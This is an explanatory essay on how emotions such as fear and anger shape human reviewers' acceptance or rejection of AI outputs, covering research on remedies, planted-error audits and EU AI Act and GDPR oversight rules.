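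### Naming the source of a feeling

If the radiologist reminds herself before she opens the scan that her heart is racing because of the lorry, she might stop treating her unease as information about the patient. Schwarz and Clore's sad students did something similar when they wrongly blamed the soundproofed room for their mood.

In 2013 Jeremy Yip and Stéphane Côté tested whether knowing the source of anxiety limits its effect on an unrelated decision. They made some participants anxious by telling them to prepare a speech, then gave them an unrelated risky choice. In the first experiment, anxiety made people more cautious mainly if they had scored low on a test of understanding emotions. In the second, anxiety no longer made low scorers more cautious if the researchers had told them where it came from.

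A reminder like this takes almost no effort. But both experiments measured risk-taking, and they were far smaller than the 7,000-person experiment, which found no carryover for a reminder to remove.

The reminder could also do harm. Some of the radiologist's unease may come from a faint bright patch that she has not consciously noticed. If she attributes all her unease to the lorry, she ignores that evidence and her sensitivity falls. She would be safer treating the reminder as a reason to look at the scan again than as a reason to ignore the feeling.

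### Reappraisal and distancing

Reappraisal means changing how one thinks about a situation in order to change how one feels about it. *A multi-country test of brief reappraisal interventions on emotions* (2021) reports an experiment with 21,644 people in 87 countries and regions during the COVID-19 pandemic. Some participants learned to reappraise, for example by thinking about the simple precautions that protect people from infection. They felt less negative and more positive than the control groups in response to both upsetting news photographs and the pandemic in general. Their intentions to wash their hands and stay at home did not weaken. The experiment did not test whether reappraisal made their judgements more accurate.

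Distancing is a form of reappraisal in which people imagine that an upsetting event is far away or long ago. *Fear From Afar, Not So Risky After All* (Mayiwar and Björklund, 2021) tested it in three preregistered studies with 1,483 people in total. In the first, fear-prone people tended to avoid gambles if they did not habitually distance themselves, and to accept them if they did. In the second, participants imagined that a decision, such as how to save jobs at a failing company, was either very close or very far away. Distance again reversed the relationship between fear and gambling, but it did not change the one between anger and gambling.

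The reversal is odd, because a remedy should make frightened people gamble as calm people do. It may not be real, since fear was not significantly related to gambling at either distance when the two were tested separately. The third study induced fear or anger about the pandemic, and neither the emotion nor distancing affected gambling. An exploratory analysis found that distancing made people less afraid and more optimistic about risks.

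That optimism would help a radiologist whose fright had made her too suspicious of the software's clearances, but it would harm one who was already too relaxed. Imagining that a patient is far away might also make a radiologist care less about missing a bleed.

Earlier research on reappraisal was more encouraging. Mayiwar and Björklund describe an experiment by Renata Heilman and colleagues in which people who reappraised a frightening or disgusting film were less influenced by it in a balloon game and a card game. In another experiment, people told to think like a trader took more risks. An instruction can evidently change how people decide as well as how they feel, and it is hard to know in advance whether a reviewer needs to decide differently.

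In Lammert's experiment with angry people, those told beforehand to stay neutral and analytical relied more on the AI's advice. Reliance seemed highest among those who also received an explanation.

This is not evidence of better review, because the lottery had no correct answer. The instruction may have made people more willing to accept any advice. If so, reviewers who read it would let through more of the software's errors.

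### Waiting

Emotions fade, so a radiologist who is upset could wait before opening a scan. When people make snap decisions, a chance to reconsider may be enough to correct the bias, as it was for the angry students in Baumann and DeSteno's study.

The right length for a wait is harder to determine for slower decisions. The obstetricians were still more likely to switch methods a day after a complication, and the Louisiana judges gave longer sentences throughout the week after an upset loss. Few employers could make reviewers wait that long. A ten-minute wait might even backfire, because people forget what caused a feeling before the feeling has gone. If the radiologist writes down the near miss before waiting, she will at least remember why she is jittery.

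### Accountability before the decision

In 1998 Jennifer Lerner, Julie Goldberg and Philip Tetlock showed people either a film clip that made them angry or a neutral one, then asked them to judge fictional cases in which someone's carelessness had injured another person. Some participants knew beforehand that they would have to explain their judgements. Anger made the other participants judge more harshly. Those who expected to explain themselves felt just as angry, but their anger influenced their judgements much less.

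This remedy worked without changing anyone's mood, so a study that measured only feelings would have missed its effect. The cases had no correct answers, however, so the experiment shows that the remedy reduced carryover, not that it made judgements more accurate.

Better evidence about how people use automation comes from a flight simulation that Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 2000. Participants who were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer problems that the automation had failed to flag, and followed fewer of its wrong instructions. These two error rates do not show whether the participants also rejected more correct instructions. The researchers also did not try to upset the participants, so the study did not test whether accountability limits the effect of emotion.

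Holding reviewers accountable can easily make them defensive rather than careful. Lerner and Tetlock concluded in a 1999 review that accountability encourages careful thought mainly when people know about it before they decide, do not know what their audience thinks, and expect to be asked how they reached the decision. People who know what the audience wants tend to decide defensively, by giving the audience that answer.

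An employer could meet these conditions by having caseworkers explain a random tenth of their decisions to a colleague from another team, who would not give an opinion beforehand. The sample would have to include automated decisions that caseworkers accepted, so that objecting did not become more work than accepting.

### Judging the case before seeing the output

A reviewer who studies a case before seeing the machine's output forms her own opinion first. In 2022 Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists who read X-rays with AI assistance. Those who had to record a provisional reading first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. On this evidence, the procedure reduces reliance on the AI without improving detection, although a study of 19 people is too small to be conclusive.

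Recording a first opinion does not fully protect people from bad advice. The dermatology professionals in Liu's analysis did this and still abandoned some of their correct answers.

The procedure also does little about emotion. It keeps the software's estimate of a 92 per cent risk of fraud from acting as an anchor, but an angry caseworker will be just as angry while forming a first opinion. Its main benefit may be that it leaves a record, so an employer could compare first opinions with final decisions and see whether a bad decision began with the caseworker or the software.

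### Warnings about AI error

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, asked people to play doctors and classify images of tissue as healthy or diseased, depending on whether most of the cells were dark or light. An AI suggested an answer for each of 60 images. It was wrong about ten, all with the same narrow 60–40 majority of one colour, and right about the ten with the opposite narrow majority, so the two sets give a rough measure of hits and false alarms.

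In the first experiment, with 175 students, one group read that 20 per cent of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another that 80 per cent were correct, and a third read neither. The other two experiments, with 198 and 243 people, used a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes. The table shows how often people misclassified the close images while the AI was on. The last row is for people who had no AI.

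| Experiment and group | Errors where the AI was wrong | Errors on close images where the AI was right |
|---|---|---|
| 1: told "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 1: told "80% correct" | 20% | 6% |
| 1: told neither | 29% | 5% |
| 2: general warning | 17% | 6% |
| 2: no warning | 30% | 6% |
| 3: general warning | 32% | 5% |
| 3: no warning | 35% | 3% |
| 3: no AI | 4% | 13% |

The first two experiments come close to passing the test, because people who read about errors followed far fewer wrong recommendations and rejected hardly any more correct ones. The third experiment repeated the second with the same warning, but the difference shrank to three points, which was not significant. The warning is not reliable, since it halved errors in one sample and barely changed them in the next.

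People with the AI made errors on about 6 per cent of the 60 images, with or without a warning, compared with 3 per cent for people working alone. The AI was wrong about one image in six, and the task was easy enough for people to do better than that unaided. Radiologists would not necessarily do better without software that reads scans, because it may well be more accurate than the AI in this experiment.

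People followed the AI even though they apparently knew it made mistakes. The students who read nothing about its accuracy estimated its error rate at 22 per cent, slightly above the true 17 per cent. In the third experiment, more than 80 per cent of those with the AI noticed that it made errors. Vicente and Matute did not measure emotion, so the experiments can't show whether a frightened or angry reviewer would respond differently to a warning.

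### A second reviewer

Two people who review a case separately can catch each other's mistakes, but the result depends on what happens when they disagree. The table uses the earlier example of 1,000 outputs, 50 of them wrong, and reviewers with d′ = 1.5 and c = 0 whose mistakes are independent.

| Rule | Errors caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 39 | 215 |
| Two reviewers, and one objection is enough | 47 | 382 |
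| Two reviewers, and both must object | 30 | 49 |
| Two reviewers, and a third settles disagreements | 43 | 124 |

With only two reviewers, either rule improves one figure and worsens the other. Adding a third reviewer improves both, and that reviewer would need to see only the 350 or so cases on which the first two disagreed.

The benefit of adding reviewers depends on their not sharing a bias. Suppose a child's death has filled the newspapers and every reviewer's criterion falls to −0.3. A single reviewer's false alarms rise from 215 to 310, or 44 per cent. With three reviewers they rise from 124 to 238, or more than 90 per cent. A second opinion is therefore a better remedy for one person's bad mood than for a shock that has affected the whole office. The second reviewer should work elsewhere if possible, and should not see the first one's verdict.

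Rotating reviewers after distressing cases is harder to assess, because there is little direct evidence on it. Moving a moderator from violent videos to spam for an hour would prevent the next violent video from seeming mild by comparison, but an hour may be too short for the distress to pass. An employer could test whether rotation helps by rotating a random half of the moderators and comparing the two halves' accuracy on cases with known answers.

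### Planted errors

Airports already test screeners this way, with software that adds fake images of weapons to X-rays of real bags and tells them afterwards whether they spotted the fakes. In 2007 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback helped people miss fewer targets when targets later became rare. The practice worked by lowering the amount of evidence people needed before they reported a target, so it suits reviewers who don't object often enough.

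An organisation can also plant errors to check whether an emotional event has changed how people review. After a notorious fraud case, for example, a benefits office could take old files whose correct outcome is certain and give some of them wrong outputs, half clearing the claimant and half accusing them. It would add an equal number of old files with correct outputs to measure how often caseworkers wrongly reject them. Caseworkers would know that some files are tests but not which ones, and the office would remove the tests before they could affect a claimant.

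For each kind of output, the office then works out the criterion from the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F:

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z is the inverse of Φ, so it turns a proportion back into a distance on the bell curve. The table shows the expected results if the fraud case moves the criterion by 0.3 in the direction that fear of fraud should push it. Each period has 175 wrong and 175 sound outputs of each kind.

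| Output and period | Wrong outputs caught | Sound outputs rejected | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearances, ordinary weeks | 135 | 40 | 0 |
| Clearances, after the fraud case | 149 | 57 | −0.3 |
| Accusations, ordinary weeks | 135 | 40 | 0 |
| Accusations, after the fraud case | 118 | 26 | +0.3 |

The combined totals would hide the shift, with 270 errors caught in ordinary weeks and 267 afterwards.

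The number 175 comes from how precisely an audit can measure a change. With n wrong and n sound outputs in each period, and a d′ of about 1.5, the standard error of the change in c is roughly √(2/n). For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a change at the usual 5 per cent threshold, the change has to be 2.8 standard errors:

0.3 = 2.8 × √(2/n), so n = 2 × (2.8/0.3)² ≈ 174

That makes 700 test files per period for the two kinds of output, or 35 for each caseworker in a team of 20. In practice the office would need more, because caseworkers will not all react to the fraud case in the same way. An audit with only 20 wrong and 20 sound outputs of each kind would detect the shift about one time in six.

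Smaller shifts are much harder to detect. The rise in child removals after publicised deaths corresponds to a shift of about 0.09, and detecting a shift that small would take some 1,900 wrong and 1,900 sound outputs of each kind. A fall of 0.3 in sensitivity does more damage than an equal shift in the criterion, but detecting it would take nearly four times as many files. A small office that finds no change therefore has little evidence that none occurred.

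Unlike the studies of judges and child protection workers, the audit uses test files that are equally difficult before and after the event, so a change in the claims cannot explain a change in the verdicts. New instructions from managers could still explain it. To separate their effect from that of emotion, the office would have to compare teams that received the same instructions but differed in how upset they were.

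### What the law requires

The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text of the AI Act's rule on human oversight. Providers, meaning the companies that develop high-risk systems, must design them so that the people overseeing them can:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
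- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. It requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Because one objection blocks a match, the rule should stop more false matches but also more true ones. Police, border and asylum authorities are exempt where the law treats the requirement as disproportionate. The article does not mention emotion or algorithm aversion.

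These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, partly because the technical standards that companies need were late. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026), the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. The first date probably applies to the caseworker's software, since Annex III includes decisions about public benefits, and the second probably applies to the radiologist's software, as part of a medical device.

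The amendment also weakened a duty that already applies. Employers and providers used to have to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it well enough. Now they only have to take measures to help staff develop that understanding. Training about emotion could be one such measure, but the rule doesn't require it.

In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) criticise the rule on automation bias for placing the duty to enable awareness of the bias on providers. Workload, training and working conditions also cause the bias, and the employer controls those. They add that providers may treat the duty as satisfied once they have put a notice in the manual. Vicente and Matute's third experiment suggests that such a notice might achieve little.

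Proving a violation would be difficult too. One bad decision does not show that a reviewer was biased, and people disagree about the right answer to many decisions, such as whether a shortlist is fair. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who might check the times of decisions for signs of inattention. An audit with planted errors would be stronger evidence, because it covers many decisions whose correct outcomes are known.

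They also worry that a rule against relying too much on AI will encourage people to reject sound outputs. Automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names, and they read this as a choice to tolerate human error more readily than machine control. They suggest that the technical standards should refer to current research on how people work with AI, including other biases. The standards would be the obvious place to address emotion, if researchers can first show that it affects review.

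Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a significant decision based solely on automated processing. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in the SCHUFA case that a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies on it decisively. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that an employer could comply with Article 14 of the AI Act and still breach Article 22 of the GDPR. A caseworker who can override a fraud score but always follows it may not count as a human decision-maker.

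### Monitoring reviewers' emotions

An employer might prefer to use cameras or wristbands to detect when a reviewer is upset. In the EU this is mostly illegal. Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act, quoted in Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*, bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The law firm Freshfields notes that the Commission's guidelines include anger and fear among the emotions covered, and that the ban exists largely because employees have little power to refuse. The ban has applied since February 2025, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported a year later that no authority had announced any enforcement.

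A hospital might argue that monitoring a radiologist keeps patients safe, but a benefits office could hardly make a safety argument about fraud. The Act treats tiredness differently because it does not count physical states such as pain and fatigue as emotions.

Even where monitoring reviewers' emotions is legal, an employer would learn little from it. Suppose reviewers are frightened on 50 of 1,000 shifts, and a detector recognises fear on 80 per cent of those shifts and wrongly reports it on 10 per cent of the others. It will raise 40 correct alerts and 95 false ones, so if the employer sends home every reviewer it flags, about 70 per cent of them will not have been frightened. The assumed accuracy is generous, since faces and skin responses often don't match what people report feeling.

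The 40 frightened reviewers might also be reviewing well, because knowing that someone is afraid barely helps to predict their judgements. The number of errors a reviewer catches is a better measure of their work. Being watched could itself make people anxious and more inclined to choose whatever is easiest to defend.

A less intrusive option is to let reviewers pass any case to a colleague without giving a reason. The radiologist could then hand over her first scan of the morning without having her pulse measured. Her employer would still have to check which cases people pass on, because reviewers might avoid difficult cases as well as upsetting ones and leave their colleagues with a harder queue.
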